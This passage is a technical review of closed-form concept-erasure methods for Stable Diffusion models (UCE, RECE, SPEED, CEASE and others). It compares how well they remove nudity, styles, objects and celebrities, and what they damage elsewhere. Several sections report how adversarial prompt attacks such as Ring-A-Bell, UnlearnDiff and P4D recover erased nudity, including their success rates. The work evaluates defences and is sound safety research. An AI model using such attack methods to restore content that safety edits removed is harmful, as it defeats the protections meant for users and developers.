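The comparison between UCE and RECE is best controlled for objects. The two methods have identical scores on the five object classes that got no extra rounds, so both evidently started from the same edited model. This is less certain for nudity, because Gong and colleagues ran UCE with the settings recommended in the UCE paper but took RECE's weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ from TIME's implementation. If those settings differed, part of the gap between the methods comes from the first edit and not from the extra rounds.

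Gong and colleagues' UCE baseline was at least not unusually weak. It reduced the count of exposed body parts from 646 to 186 on the 4,703 I2P prompts. In *ActErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same prompts and found a similar drop, from 665 to 182.

### Nudity and other unsafe content

Three rounds lowered the count from 186 to 66, a reduction of 65%, and increased the editing time from 1.2 to 3.4 seconds. With the rounds, the closed-form method left fewer parts than three trained methods that had beaten UCE on this test: Selective Amnesia (163), ESD (121), and Concept Ablation (95), which retrains the whole U-Net.

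The totals include feet, bellies and armpits, so it is worth separating them from the parts that most people would call nudity.

| Detected parts | Unedited | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breasts, genitals, buttocks | 304 | 75 | 18 |
| Feet, bellies, armpits | 342 | 111 | 48 |

The extra rounds cut the number of explicit body parts that UCE had left from 75 to 18, a fall of 76%, and the number of other body parts by 57%, so the gain didn't come only from covering non-explicit parts such as arms. Gong and colleagues generated only one image per prompt, but the fall in explicit parts is too large to be chance. They do not report the count after each round, so most of the gain may have come from the first.

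In a broader test, RECE erased eleven themes together, including hate, violence, suicide and blood, in two rounds. The Q16 classifier flagged 35.6% of the unedited model's I2P images as inappropriate, compared with 15.6% of UCE's and 8.5% of RECE's. The rate fell in all seven categories of the benchmark. For sexual content, it fell from 16.2% with UCE to 8.6% with RECE, and for violence from 23.3% to 14.2%, the highest remaining rate. The rate for illegal activity fell from 9.8% to 6.1%, although it was not one of the eleven themes.

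### Female and male nudity

RECE removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. Counting only breasts and genitals, the I2P images contained:

| | Unedited | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female parts | 204 | 37 | 8 |
| Male parts | 56 | 27 | 10 |

Gong and colleagues trace this to the bias described earlier. The word "nudity" alone produced 89 female parts and one male part, and the derived embedding has the same bias. Every later round has the same target, the keys and values of "nudity", and none of them shifts it towards male bodies.

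This explains why male nudity survived, but the imbalance came mainly from UCE's first edit, which removed 82% of the female parts and only 52% of the male ones. The extra rounds then removed 78% of the remaining female parts and 63% of the remaining male ones. This gap is smaller, and so few male parts were left that it could be due to chance.

The bias isn't inevitable, since Selective Amnesia left 48 female body parts and only 4 male ones. RECE also accepts several targets and derives an embedding for each, so a developer could add a phrase such as "naked man" as a target. Gong and colleagues did not try this, and they conclude only that better erasure requires awareness of the model's biases.

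### Styles and objects

The gain from one round was small for artistic styles. Gong and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style from one model and Kelly McKernan's from another, then measured the LPIPS distance between images from the original and edited models. They used 20 prompts for each of ten artists.

| Erased artist | Method | Change in the erased style | Change in other styles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
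| Van Gogh | UCE | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Van Gogh | RECE | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Kelly McKernan | UCE | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Kelly McKernan | RECE | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

RECE has the best score for both artists when the change in other artists' styles is subtracted from the change in the erased style, which weights erasure and preservation equally. ESD changed the erased styles more than RECE did (0.40 and 0.37) but scored worse because it also changed the other artists' styles. For Van Gogh, extra change in other artists' styles offset half of what the extra round gained in erasure.

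For objects, the paper reports that the classifier recognised the erased class in 2.6% of images after UCE and 0.3% after RECE. These averages cover ten classes, five of which got no round. For the five that did, the fall is from about 5.1% to 0.6%:

| Class | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Church | 8.4% | 2.0% |
| Parachute | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Golf ball | 0.8% | 0.0% |
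| English springer | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Almost all of the gain comes from garbage trucks and churches. With 500 images per class, UCE failed on 74 images of garbage trucks, 42 of churches, 7 of parachutes, 4 of golf balls and 1 of a springer. (RECE's 0.9% for parachutes would be four and a half images, so that figure must be wrong.) One round can therefore repair an edit that clearly failed, but it has little to improve on ordinary prompts when UCE has already worked. For garbage trucks, the repair also made the model less accurate on other objects.

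### Prompts designed to bring nudity back

The main claim for RECE is that erasing derived embeddings makes a model harder to attack. Ordinary prompts don't test this, so Gong and colleagues used three attack tools, which differ in what the attacker must have.

| Tool | What the attacker needs | UCE | RECE | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | A text encoder, but not the edited model | 33.1% | 13.4% | 60% |
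| UnlearnDiff | The edited model's weights | 79.6% | 65.5% | 18% |
| P4D | The edited model's weights and an unedited model | 80.3% | 64.8% | 19% |

The paper reports 143 prompts, but these rates all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 142. Out of 142 prompts, Ring-A-Bell succeeded with 47 against UCE and 19 against RECE, while UnlearnDiff succeeded with 113 against UCE and 93 against RECE. These differences are large enough to take seriously, but the largest gain in the table depends on Gong and colleagues' own version of Ring-A-Bell, which they wrote because the original code was not yet public.

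For open models, the results for UnlearnDiff and P4D matter most. The extra rounds helped against these attacks, but an attacker could still recover nudity with about two thirds of the prompts.

### Repeats by other groups

Two other groups compared UCE and RECE on several sets of nudity prompts. *Empty SPACE*, the paper on the provably convergent method SPACE, uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, and *TRCE*, by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), uses version 1.4. Both include prompts from MMA-Diffusion, another attack that needs only a text encoder. The table gives the share of prompts that produced nudity.

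| Comparison | Prompts | UCE | RECE | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Empty SPACE* | I2P, nudity | 39.4% | 17.6% | 55% |
| | Ring-A-Bell | 65.3% | 17.9% | 73% |
| | MMA-Diffusion, openly explicit | 46.0% | 15.8% | 66% |
| | MMA-Diffusion, adversarial | 61.9% | 20.9% | 66% |
| | MMA-Diffusion, adversarial, cleaned | 50.3% | 13.7% | 73% |
| Chen and colleagues | I2P, sexual | 8.2% | 6.3% | 22% |
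| | Ring-A-Bell | 13.9% | 6.3% | 55% |
| | MMA-Diffusion | 30.8% | 23.1% | 25% |
| | P4D | 44.0% | 32.0% | 27% |
| | UnlearnDiff | 19.7% | 15.5% | 21% |

RECE did better than UCE on all ten sets, which is good evidence that the extra rounds help on models of this generation. The size of the gain is much less certain, because the rounds removed more than half of UCE's failures on every set in the first comparison but usually about a quarter in the second.

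UCE left far less to remove in the second comparison. When Chen and colleagues tried to erase "sexual" content, UCE failed on 8.2% of the 931 I2P prompts with that label, compared with 39.4% of a harder selection of 142 prompts in the first comparison. The words given to UCE may explain part of the difference, since a first edit that covers more of the concept leaves less for later rounds to remove.

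The absolute rates can hardly be compared across papers. For UCE under Ring-A-Bell, they range from 14% in Chen and colleagues' test to between 62% and 75% in the three sets that Sun and colleagues used. The effect of the extra rounds can be judged only by comparing UCE and RECE in the same test. Sun and colleagues compare their method with six others, including UCE but not RECE, so their figures don't provide this comparison.

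Chen and colleagues also have a table covering all the I2P categories, in which RECE again reaches 8.5% and UCE 15.6%. They copied both rows from the RECE paper, so the matching figures don't independently confirm its results.

### Why the gain is larger when the attacker lacks the weights

Gong and colleagues found that the extra rounds lowered attack success rates by fairly similar amounts: 20 percentage points for Ring-A-Bell, 14 for UnlearnDiff and 15 for P4D. Relative to UCE's rates, the reduction was more than half for Ring-A-Bell but under a fifth for the other two.

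This is partly because an attacker with the weights can adapt. UnlearnDiff and P4D search for prompts that work on the edited model, so when a round blocks some prompts, they search for others. Ring-A-Bell creates its prompts without using the edited model, so it can't adapt to an extra round. UnlearnDiff and P4D therefore come closer to testing whether any prompt still works, whereas Ring-A-Bell tests only one kind.

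The UnlearnDiff attack succeeds much more often against RECE when its prompts are optimised against that model. Chen and colleagues used ready-made sets of attack prompts instead of running each tool against each model. Their UnlearnDiff prompts produced sexual content more often with ESD (77.5%) than with the unedited model (57.8%), so they had probably been optimised against ESD. The same prompts succeeded against RECE 15.5% of the time. When Gong and colleagues ran UnlearnDiff against RECE, it succeeded 65.5% of the time.

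The direction of the derived embedding probably matters too. After UCE's edit, Ring-A-Bell prompts worked better than ordinary I2P prompts, at 65.3% against 39.4% in the SPACE paper's test and 13.9% against 8.2% in Chen and colleagues'. After RECE, the rates were nearly equal in the first test (17.9% and 17.6%) and equal in the second (6.3%). The comparison is rough because the prompt sets differ, but both tests show the same pattern. The algebra suggests that, without a preserved set, the derived embedding is usually an exaggerated version of the target. A prompt written to make the text encoder represent nudity as strongly as possible is likely to lie in a similar direction. The extra rounds would then block these prompts more effectively than prompts that hint at nudity in other ways.

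A third group's result fits this. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested RECE on the I2P prompts from the UnlearnDiff test set without any attack and detected nudity in 15.5% of the images. Gong and colleagues reported a slightly lower rate, 13.4%, under Ring-A-Bell, probably for the same prompts. Ring-A-Bell may therefore be no more effective against RECE than the original prompts, and its low success rate is weak evidence of how well RECE would resist a better attack.

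### Attackers who adapt to the edited model

Yin and colleagues also attacked RECE models with other concepts erased, using 50 prompts for each. They include no UCE results, so their figures measure how robust RECE is but not what the rounds contributed. (Their three attack results for nudity come from the RECE paper.)

| Erased concept | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
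| Van Gogh | 14% | 20% | 64% | 64% |
| Church | 4% | 0% | 46% | 54% |
| Parachute | 2% | 4% | 26% | 40% |
| Garbage truck | 0% | 0% | 6% | 12% |
| Tench | 0% | 0% | 4% | 10% |

The results here also differ between attackers with and without the weights. For Van Gogh, RECE was weaker than ESD, against which P4D succeeded 26% of the time and UnlearnDiff 36%. Gong and colleagues had shown only example pictures for attacks on styles, and judged the two methods similar. Their LPIPS scores already suggested that ESD was stronger, since it changed the erased style more.

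The erasure of tench resisted the attacks best, although Gong and colleagues used no extra rounds for it. If Yin and colleagues followed the published settings, their tench model was a UCE model, and a single edit was enough to resist most of these attacks. Church is harder to erase even with an extra round, possibly because more words evoke a church, such as "steeple" or "altar", than evoke a tench. Repeating this test with UCE models would show which concepts need the extra rounds.

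Yin and colleagues average the nudity results across ordinary prompts and the three attacks, which gives RECE 39.8%. Five other methods also search for inputs that restore the concept, but remove them by training, and their averages range from 16.4% to 30.2%. Yin and colleagues' own method, S-GRACE, averages 8.8%. RECE takes seconds and S-GRACE takes four minutes, but the difference matters little to a developer who edits a model once before publishing it.

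Learned tokens give an attacker more freedom than typed prompts. In the test by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues described earlier, they recovered the erased concept in 71.2% of UCE's images and 58.2% of RECE's. This 18% relative reduction is almost the same as for UnlearnDiff and P4D, although the concepts and the attack were different. Against attackers who can adapt to the edited model, the extra rounds seem to remove a little under a fifth of UCE's failures.

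Weng and colleagues ran a wider set of tests with learned tokens and inverted noise on ESD, UCE and a trained method called Receler, but they did not test RECE. (Their IRECE module, which disturbs parts of the picture during generation, is unrelated to RECE.) Receler is the closest relative of RECE in their study because it also looks for prompts that restore the concept and then erases them. Tokens learned on the edited model succeeded 56.0% of the time against Receler, compared with 90.4% against UCE. With tokens learned on the original model, the erased object appeared in only 12.4% of Receler's images.

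Alternating search and erasure can therefore give some protection against learned tokens. But when Weng and colleagues started generation from inverted noise with an empty prompt, Receler reproduced the object in 94.4% of images, about as often as UCE. RECE would probably do no better, because the prompt is empty.

### Could a better single edit do as well?

UCE applied to the word "nudity" is a fair control, but it is not the best possible single edit. A developer could make the edit stronger, run it for longer, or choose its vectors more carefully. If one of these changes worked as well as the extra rounds, the search would be unnecessary.

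*Empty SPACE* describes an experiment on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, in which increasing the weight of UCE's erasing term never removed Van Gogh's style cleanly. Instead, the images gradually stopped matching their prompts. This agrees with the earlier algebra for a single target, in which changing the weight $\lambda_2$ changes the edit's strength but doesn't make it more selective.

Repetition alone doesn't help. Without its sparsity term, SPACE minimises UCE's objective in small steps, and after 1,000 steps the images looked much like UCE's. This is expected, because both processes lead to the same minimum. It also suggests that whatever RECE gains comes from the new vectors it erases, not from editing several times.

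Choosing better vectors helps. The first stage of TRCE, Chen and colleagues' method, is a single closed-form edit that uses essentially the same formula as UCE. They asked GPT-4o for 20 synonyms of the unwanted concept and placed each in 15 sentence templates to make 300 prompts. For each prompt, the edit redirects the first end marker to the end marker of a similar prompt with a safe concept, such as a person wearing clothes.

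| Prompts | UCE | RECE | TRCE, first stage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual | 8.2% | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 30.8% | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| P4D | 44.0% | 32.0% | 8.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 13.9% | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| UnlearnDiff | 19.7% | 15.5% | 12.0% |

One edit with well-chosen vectors beat RECE, which is UCE plus three extra rounds, on four of the five sets. RECE did better only on Ring-A-Bell, where its derived embeddings seem most useful. The number of synonyms alone can't explain this result. When Chen and colleagues edited the keyword's vector instead of the end marker's, the average attack success rate over the four attack sets rose from 9.8% to 53.1%. The end marker works better because its vector captures the meaning of the whole prompt, even when the prompt doesn't contain the keyword.

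This is a serious challenge to RECE's search. RECE looks for one vector that behaves like the original word, but it doesn't require that vector to resemble the text encoder's output for a sentence. TRCE takes its vectors from real sentences, so its edit acts on the kind of vectors that typed prompts produce. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because TRCE also uses different anchors and preserved prompts, and because none of its attack prompts were adapted to the edited model. A developer could also combine the two approaches by applying TRCE's edit first and then running RECE's search to find what the edit missed.

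### Larger and newer models

On Stable Diffusion XL, the extra rounds help less and have larger drawbacks. In the nudity test in *Empty SPACE*, 61 images from the unedited model contained exposed body parts, compared with 37 from UCE, 23 from RECE and 16 from SPACE. RECE removed 38% of UCE's failures, compared with 55% on the smaller model with I2P nudity prompts. Detections of female breasts fell only from 13 to 10. SPACE had an advantage in this test because it redirected "nude woman" to "woman with clothes", while UCE kept the target "nudity", which worked better for UCE.

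UCE barely erases styles on the larger model, and RECE, which has a stronger effect, also affects styles it should preserve. The table shows how often CLIP still matched the images with their style after each method erased Van Gogh and Monet together.

| Style | Should be | Unedited | UCE | RECE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | erased | 100% | 82% | 70% | 68% |
| Monet | erased | 100% | 86% | 86% | 74% |
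| Picasso | kept | 100% | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| Watercolor | kept | 100% | 96% | 86% | 88% |
| Hokusai | kept | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Warhol | kept | 98% | 96% | 84% | 88% |

Compared with UCE, RECE lowered recognition of the two erased styles by 6 points on average and recognition of the four kept styles by 14. Recognition of Picasso's style fell by twice as many points as recognition of Van Gogh's. The Picasso images also changed slightly more than the Van Gogh images, with a Kernel Inception Distance of 0.053 against 0.047. Like FID, this metric compares the statistics of two sets of images. CLIP's accuracy on Monet was no lower than with UCE, but a separate score for how well the images matched their prompts fell.

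This is a poor trade-off compared with the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where one round changed Van Gogh's style twice as much as the others. The penalty weight may be responsible. Its effect depends on the scale and number of the matrices, so a value of $\lambda$ tuned on the old model would not have the same effect on the much larger one. Retuning it might improve RECE's results. RECE also needed 16 GB of graphics memory for these edits, twice as much as UCE.

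All of the direct comparisons of UCE and RECE described here use models built around a U-Net with cross-attention layers. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, text and image vectors instead pass through shared attention layers, and the text vectors change along the way. The keys and values in later layers therefore depend on the image and the diffusion step, so RECE's equations no longer describe them. Kumar and colleagues, who remove concepts from both models, list RECE among the closed-form edits and write that such edits can be applied across models, but this doesn't establish that the extra rounds would help in FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5.

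This kind of edit may still be possible in the newer design. Kumar and colleagues point out that these models pass the text through a narrow transformation before it enters the main network. UCE's edit is equivalent to a linear filter on the text embeddings, so if that transformation begins with a linear layer, a developer could fold the filter into that layer. The search for a derived embedding would then involve one matrix instead of 32. An attacker could still look for a way around the edit.

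## What the accumulated edits do to unrelated images

Every prompt passes through the key and value matrices that RECE edits, so each round of editing can also change images unrelated to the target concept. To measure these side effects for nudity erasure, Gong and colleagues compared each edited model's images for 30,000 COCO captions with the unedited model's.

| Method | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
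| Unedited model | – | 31.33 |
| UCE | 1.82 | 31.26 |
| RECE, three rounds | 2.82 | 30.95 |
| ESD | 3.73 | 30.45 |
| Concept Ablation | 7.87 | 31.16 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.34 | 30.57 |

The three rounds raised FID by about half. UCE's edit alone lowered the CLIP score by 0.07, and adding the rounds increased the drop to 0.38. Judging by FID, the three trained methods all changed the images more, although Concept Ablation's images matched their captions better than RECE's. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* includes a similar nudity test with 1,000 captions, in which UCE lowered the CLIP score by 0.08 and RECE lowered it by 0.34. Its FID values are far higher, at 38.60 for UCE and 40.37 for RECE, probably because small samples inflate FID.

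Erasing garbage trucks did much more damage to the other classes. After UCE, the classifier still recognised 78.7% of the images of the other nine classes, but one round of RECE lowered this to 65.4%. The same round lowered recognition of garbage trucks from 14.8% to zero. This 13.3-point loss is hard to see in the average over all ten erasures, which it lowers by only 1.3 points. Gong and colleagues used the mild penalty of 0.001 for this class and found more damage with weaker penalties in their tests of $\lambda$, so the setting may be partly responsible.

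Other comparisons of UCE and RECE don't isolate the effect of the rounds. In the orthogonal-erasure paper, accuracy on unrelated classes averaged 98.5% with both methods across five single-object erasures, but the erased class "automobile" was recognised in 4.7% of images with UCE and 36.1% with RECE. When Van Gogh's style was erased, RECE changed the COCO images less than UCE did (an FID of 8.05 against 14.53) and left more of the style. An extra edit should normally remove more of the erased concept and change unrelated images more, so the two methods probably started from different first edits.

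### How a round reaches words that UCE left alone

Suppose a round erases the derived embedding $c'$ and changes a key or value matrix from $W$ to $W'$. For a single target, an unrelated embedding $d$ then changes by

$$W' d - W d = W (c^* - c')\, \frac{c'^T A^{-1} d}{1 + c'^T A^{-1} c'} .$$

The size of the change is proportional to an overlap, as with UCE's first edit, but here the overlap is $c'^T A^{-1} d$. Without a preserved set, the derived embedding is usually the target minus some of the anchor, so a round also disturbs words that overlap with the anchor but not the target.

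This can affect a word that has nothing in common with the target. Take the earlier case of a target and anchor of equal length, 60 degrees apart, in which the exact preimage is $3c - 2c^*$. Let $d$ have the same length, at right angles to the target and 60 degrees from the anchor. UCE leaves $d$ alone. But its overlap with the exact preimage is negative, so erasing that preimage pushes $d$ away from the anchor. In the edited model, $d$ then has the keys and values that the original model gave to roughly

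$$d + 0.21\,(c - c^*) .$$

The word has moved towards the target by about a fifth of the distance between anchor and target. In this case, a round meant to remove nudity would add a little nudity to a word that resembles the anchor.

The anchor also moves. In the two-dimensional example, UCE's edit leaves it at $(0, 1)$, but the first round moves it to about $(0.05, 0.95)$, the second to $(0.05, 1.12)$ and the third to $(0.09, 1.88)$. Two dimensions exaggerate the effect, but the anchor is an especially bad embedding to disturb. For nudity, it is the empty text, which classifier-free guidance uses for every image.

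The size penalty is another source of damage. For a single target without a preserved set, the exact preimage is a combination of the target and anchor, so an edit using it does not affect embeddings at right angles to both. The penalty shrinks different directions by different amounts, depending on the original weights, which can tilt $c'$ out of the plane containing the target and anchor. It may then overlap with words that an edit using the exact preimage would not affect.

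### Why listing a concept does not protect it fully

UCE and RECE accept a preserved set, but they only penalise changes to it. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much a listed concept must still change. Write $N = A + c c^T$ for the matrix that UCE inverts, and let $p$ be a preserved embedding. If, for some positive number $\kappa$,

$$c^T N^{-1} p \ge \kappa\, c^T N^{-1} c ,$$

then the weight change $\Delta W$ satisfies

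$$\|\Delta W p\| \ge \kappa\, \|\Delta W c\| .$$

The proof rests on the fact that a single-target edit moves every embedding along the same line, so the ratio of the two changes is the ratio of $c^T N^{-1} p$ to $c^T N^{-1} c$. (Zhang and colleagues leave the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ out of $N$, but the argument is the same with them.)

In the earlier example, where the preserved concept $p$ is halfway between target and anchor, $p$ moves 0.71 times as far as the target without protection and 0.47 times as far with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$. The theorem also applies to each round of RECE, with $c'$ in place of $c$. The damage doesn't necessarily grow with every round, because one edit can partly cancel another.

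### Erasing many concepts at once

SPEED, another closed-form method, replaces most of UCE's penalty with a near-prohibition. It collects the preserved embeddings as the columns of a matrix $C_0$ and finds the eigenvectors of $C_0 C_0^T$ whose eigenvalues are below 0.1. These are directions in which the preserved concepts have almost no component. The projection $P$ onto those directions then multiplies the weight change $\Delta$ from the right, so that

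$$(\Delta P)\, C_0 \approx 0 .$$

The threshold is a compromise. A higher one leaves more room for the edit but lets it affect the preserved concepts more.

The difference matters most when a developer erases many concepts together. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* compares SPEED, UCE, RECE and its own method, OCE, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each method erased 10, 50 or 100 celebrities in one operation. The table shows how often a face detector recognised the erased celebrities and 100 others afterwards, along with the CLIP score on COCO captions.

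| Method | Erased, of 10 | Others | CLIP | Erased, of 100 | Others | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.4% | 97.5% | 26.56 | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26.56 |
| UCE | 2.5% | 90.9% | 25.83 | 58.7% | 76.8% | 25.23 |
| RECE | 0.3% | 80.0% | 19.70 | 0.0% | 21.8% | 12.93 |
| SPEED | 3.2% | 96.5% | 26.55 | 5.2% | 92.7% | 26.29 |
| OCE | 0.6% | 96.9% | 26.53 | 3.4% | 94.4% | 26.33 |

Erasing ten celebrities with RECE lowered the CLIP score by 6.9 points, compared with about 0.4 for erasing nudity. After 100 were erased, the detector recognised none of them, but it also missed most of the celebrities who had not been erased, so its failure to recognise the erased ones is weak evidence of erasure. FID rose from 90 for ten celebrities to 219 for 50, then fell to 140 for 100 even though the CLIP score kept falling, which suggests that FID is not a reliable way to compare damage once most images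 are broken.

The shared anchor is a likely explanation. If every celebrity's name is redirected to "person", the derived embeddings tend to share a component pointing away from "person", and erasing them all edits that component repeatedly. The settings may also have contributed. Gong and colleagues published no penalty weight or number of rounds for celebrities, and the values that work for nudity may not suit ten names at once.

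### A hundred erasures in a row

Requests to remove a person or an artist may arrive one at a time. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* tests this case by starting each erasure from the weights left by the previous one. It covers 100 celebrities, 100 artistic styles and 100 "instances" (objects or characters), with "person", "art" and "object" as their respective anchors. Each task has a fixed list of 100 other concepts to preserve.

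The table gives the FID for 1,000 COCO captions after the hundredth erasure, measured against the unedited model's images. CEASE is the method the paper introduces.

| Model and task | UCE | RECE | SPEED | CEASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, celebrities | 241.4 | 616.5 | 107.2 | 46.2 |
| SD 1.4, styles | 228.0 | 371.6 | 188.8 | 50.3 |
| SD 1.4, instances | 276.3 | 427.6 | 78.0 | 62.1 |
| SD 1.5, celebrities | 294.4 | 610.4 | 102.1 | 46.2 |
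| SD 1.5, styles | 210.2 | 610.4 | 186.7 | 44.0 |
| SD 1.5, instances | 264.1 | 610.4 | 86.7 | 53.5 |
| SD 2.1, celebrities | 48.5 | 614.3 | 41.9 | 38.2 |
| SD 2.1, styles | 40.3 | 403.6 | 50.3 | 37.7 |
| SD 2.1, instances | 135.4 | 419.1 | 51.2 | 43.1 |

Before any edits, a vision-language model asked to name the person in each Stable Diffusion 1.4 image recognised 70.6% of the preserved celebrities. After 100 edits, it recognised 65.9% with CEASE, 54.4% with SPEED, and none with UCE or RECE. Results were similar for preserved instances, with 71.0% recognised after CEASE, 66.2% after SPEED, 0.2% after UCE, and none after RECE.

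RECE's highest scores probably come from a numerical breakdown. In all three tasks on version 1.5, and for celebrities on the other two versions, its COCO images have the same CLIP score, 16.28, and the same LPIPS distance, 1.002. These matches strongly suggest that the models drew the same picture for every caption. The paper describes the outputs of RECE and two other methods as black or noise, and an image generator typically returns a black picture when its numbers overflow. RECE's FID of 616.5 therefore shows that the model no longer works, so it makes little sense to compare it with UCE's 241.4 as a degree of damage.

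A failed repeat run also supports this reading. The paper lists three rounds of RECE for each request, but a repeat run with three rounds stopped at request 61 because the program could not invert a matrix. In exact arithmetic this cannot happen, because the terms $\lambda I$ and $\lambda_2 I$ make both of the matrices that RECE inverts positive definite. The other numbers must have overflowed or grown so large that rounding erased these terms.

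UCE also failed on versions 1.4 and 1.5, so the rounds are not the only cause. The two methods differed more on version 2.1, which has a different text encoder. There, UCE kept 68.2% of the preserved celebrities recognisable, down from 75.6%, while RECE again kept none. However, UCE also left 47.0% of the erased celebrities recognisable, and its settings were gentler. It used a weight of 1.0 for preservation and 0.5 for limiting the overall change to the model's parameters, whereas RECE used 0.1 for each. A fair comparison would use the same weights for both methods.

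Gong and colleagues designed RECE to erase a whole set of concepts from the original model in a few rounds, not to handle a sequence of requests as in this test. If each request takes an initial UCE edit and three rounds, the sequence adds up to 400 edits, compared with four for their nudity model.

### Why edits in sequence do more damage

After UCE erased 100 celebrities together, the model's COCO images had a CLIP score of 25.23, compared with 13.15 when UCE erased them one after another. The scores come from two papers with different settings, but the gap is large, and the algebra suggests why there would be one. A joint edit balances all the targets in one least-squares problem. In a sequence, each edit protects only the current model's outputs, including any errors from earlier edits, and nothing pulls the model back toward its original state.

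The CEASE paper shows how these errors add up. For a single target, each edit has rank one, so we can write the change from edit $i$ as $\Delta_i = a_i b_i^T$. In UCE's case,

$$a_i = W_{i-1}(c^* - c_i), \qquad b_i = \frac{A^{-1} c_i}{1 + c_i^T A^{-1} c_i} .$$

The vector $b_i$ determines how strongly an embedding triggers the edit, and $a_i$ is the direction in which the edit pushes the resulting key or value. After $n$ edits, the squared disturbance of an unrelated embedding $d$ is

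$$\Big\| \sum_i \Delta_i d \Big\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} (b_i^T d)(b_j^T d)(a_i^T a_j) .$$

Now split $d$ into a part along the anchor and a part $d_\perp$ at right angles to it, so that $d = \eta\, c^* + d_\perp$. The sum separates into three:

$$\eta^2 \sum_{i,j} (b_i^T c^*)(b_j^T c^*)(a_i^T a_j) \;+\; \sum_{i,j} (b_i^T d_\perp)(b_j^T d_\perp)(a_i^T a_j) \;+\; 2\eta \sum_{i,j} (b_i^T c^*)(b_j^T d_\perp)(a_i^T a_j) .$$

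The first sum comes from the shared anchor. All the edits use the same $c^*$, so any prompt with a component along it can trigger all of them. The second depends on how much the edits push in the same direction, and the third combines both effects. If no edit responds to the anchor ($b_i^T c^* = 0$ for every $i$), the first and third sums vanish. If different edits also push at right angles, only $n$ of the $n^2$ terms remain.

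A hundred edits that each push a word by one unit move it by 100 units if they all push in the same direction, but by only 10 if they push at right angles to one another. If the edits share an anchor, their pushes are likely to align somewhat, because every $a_i$ contains a push towards the anchor's output.

The paper applies this decomposition to a series of different concepts. Applying it to RECE's rounds on one concept is an inference, but the formula carries over with $c'$ in place of $c_i$ because every round uses the same anchor. In the two-dimensional example, $b_i^T c^*$ is 0 for UCE's first edit and then about −0.06, 0.20 and 0.71 for the three rounds. The third round moves the anchor so far because this last value is large. With only four edits, the number of pairs matters much less than how strongly each edit responds to the anchor. Adding the anchor to the preserved set would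 reduce that response and add almost no computing time.

A developer could also set each preserved concept's target to its output in the original model rather than after the previous round. This would push each edit to correct earlier errors, and the objective would still be a sum of squares with an exact solution. RECE already keeps a copy of the original matrices for its search, so the change would need no extra data.

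### Protecting the anchor

CEASE adds two constraints to SPEED. The first requires $\Delta_i c^* = 0$, which keeps the anchor's output fixed. SPEED already protects the empty text this way, but not the current task's anchor.

The second constraint deals with edits that push in the same direction. CEASE adds up all the past weight changes and uses a singular value decomposition, which orders their output directions by size, to find the dominant ones. Let $\hat U$ hold those directions as its columns. When past edits substantially affect the current target, CEASE removes these directions from the new change:

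$$\Delta_i \leftarrow (I - \hat U \hat U^T)\, \Delta_i .$$

It needs to store only the sum of past changes, so memory doesn't grow with the number of requests. Each request takes about 13 seconds on one H100 graphics card, and the two constraints add about 2% to SPEED's editing time.

Protecting the anchor accounts for most of the gain. In the celebrity test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SPEED's FID fell from 107.2 to 48.6 with the first constraint alone, to 59.7 with the second alone, and to 46.2 with both. This is good evidence that the anchor matters, because the method and settings were otherwise the same.

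The paper's direct measurements of interference are less convincing. UCE's final interference score for COCO prompts was slightly lower than CEASE's, although its images were far worse. The plot doubles UCE's values, which puts its curve above CEASE's. The measurements cover only changes to the value matrices, but UCE also edits the keys, and those edits may cause the damage. The paper acknowledges that the measure cannot rank methods by image quality.

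CEASE also erases less. After 100 requests on version 1.4, the judge recognised 3.5% of the erased celebrities with CEASE and 0.3% with SPEED. On version 2.1, the figures were 34.2% and 12.2% for celebrities, and 47.7% and 34.6% for instances. CEASE may therefore preserve more on version 2.1 partly because its edits are weaker. Its FID also wasn't the lowest in every test. For styles on version 1.4, a trained method called Sculpting Memory had a lower FID, 42.5, but did worse at preserving the styles meant to be kept.

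### A strict constraint and the missing preimage

Double Projections, the method of Zhang and colleagues, allows no change to the preserved embeddings, rather than tolerating a small one. The table compares it with UCE. "Still recognised" is the share of images in which a classifier still detected the erased concept, and "loss" is the drop in accuracy on the other concepts, in percentage points.

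| Test | UCE, still recognised | Double Projections, still recognised | UCE, loss | Double Projections, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, SD 1.4 | 7.8% | 0.8% | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Objects, SD 1.5 | 10.5% | 0.7% | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Styles, SD 1.4 | 14.5% | 11.7% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Objects, FLUX | 23.9% | 1.0% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its discussion of FLUX gives UCE's loss on other concepts as 23.9%, but that number is the share of erased objects still recognised. The actual difference in preservation on FLUX is 2.2 points against 0.6.

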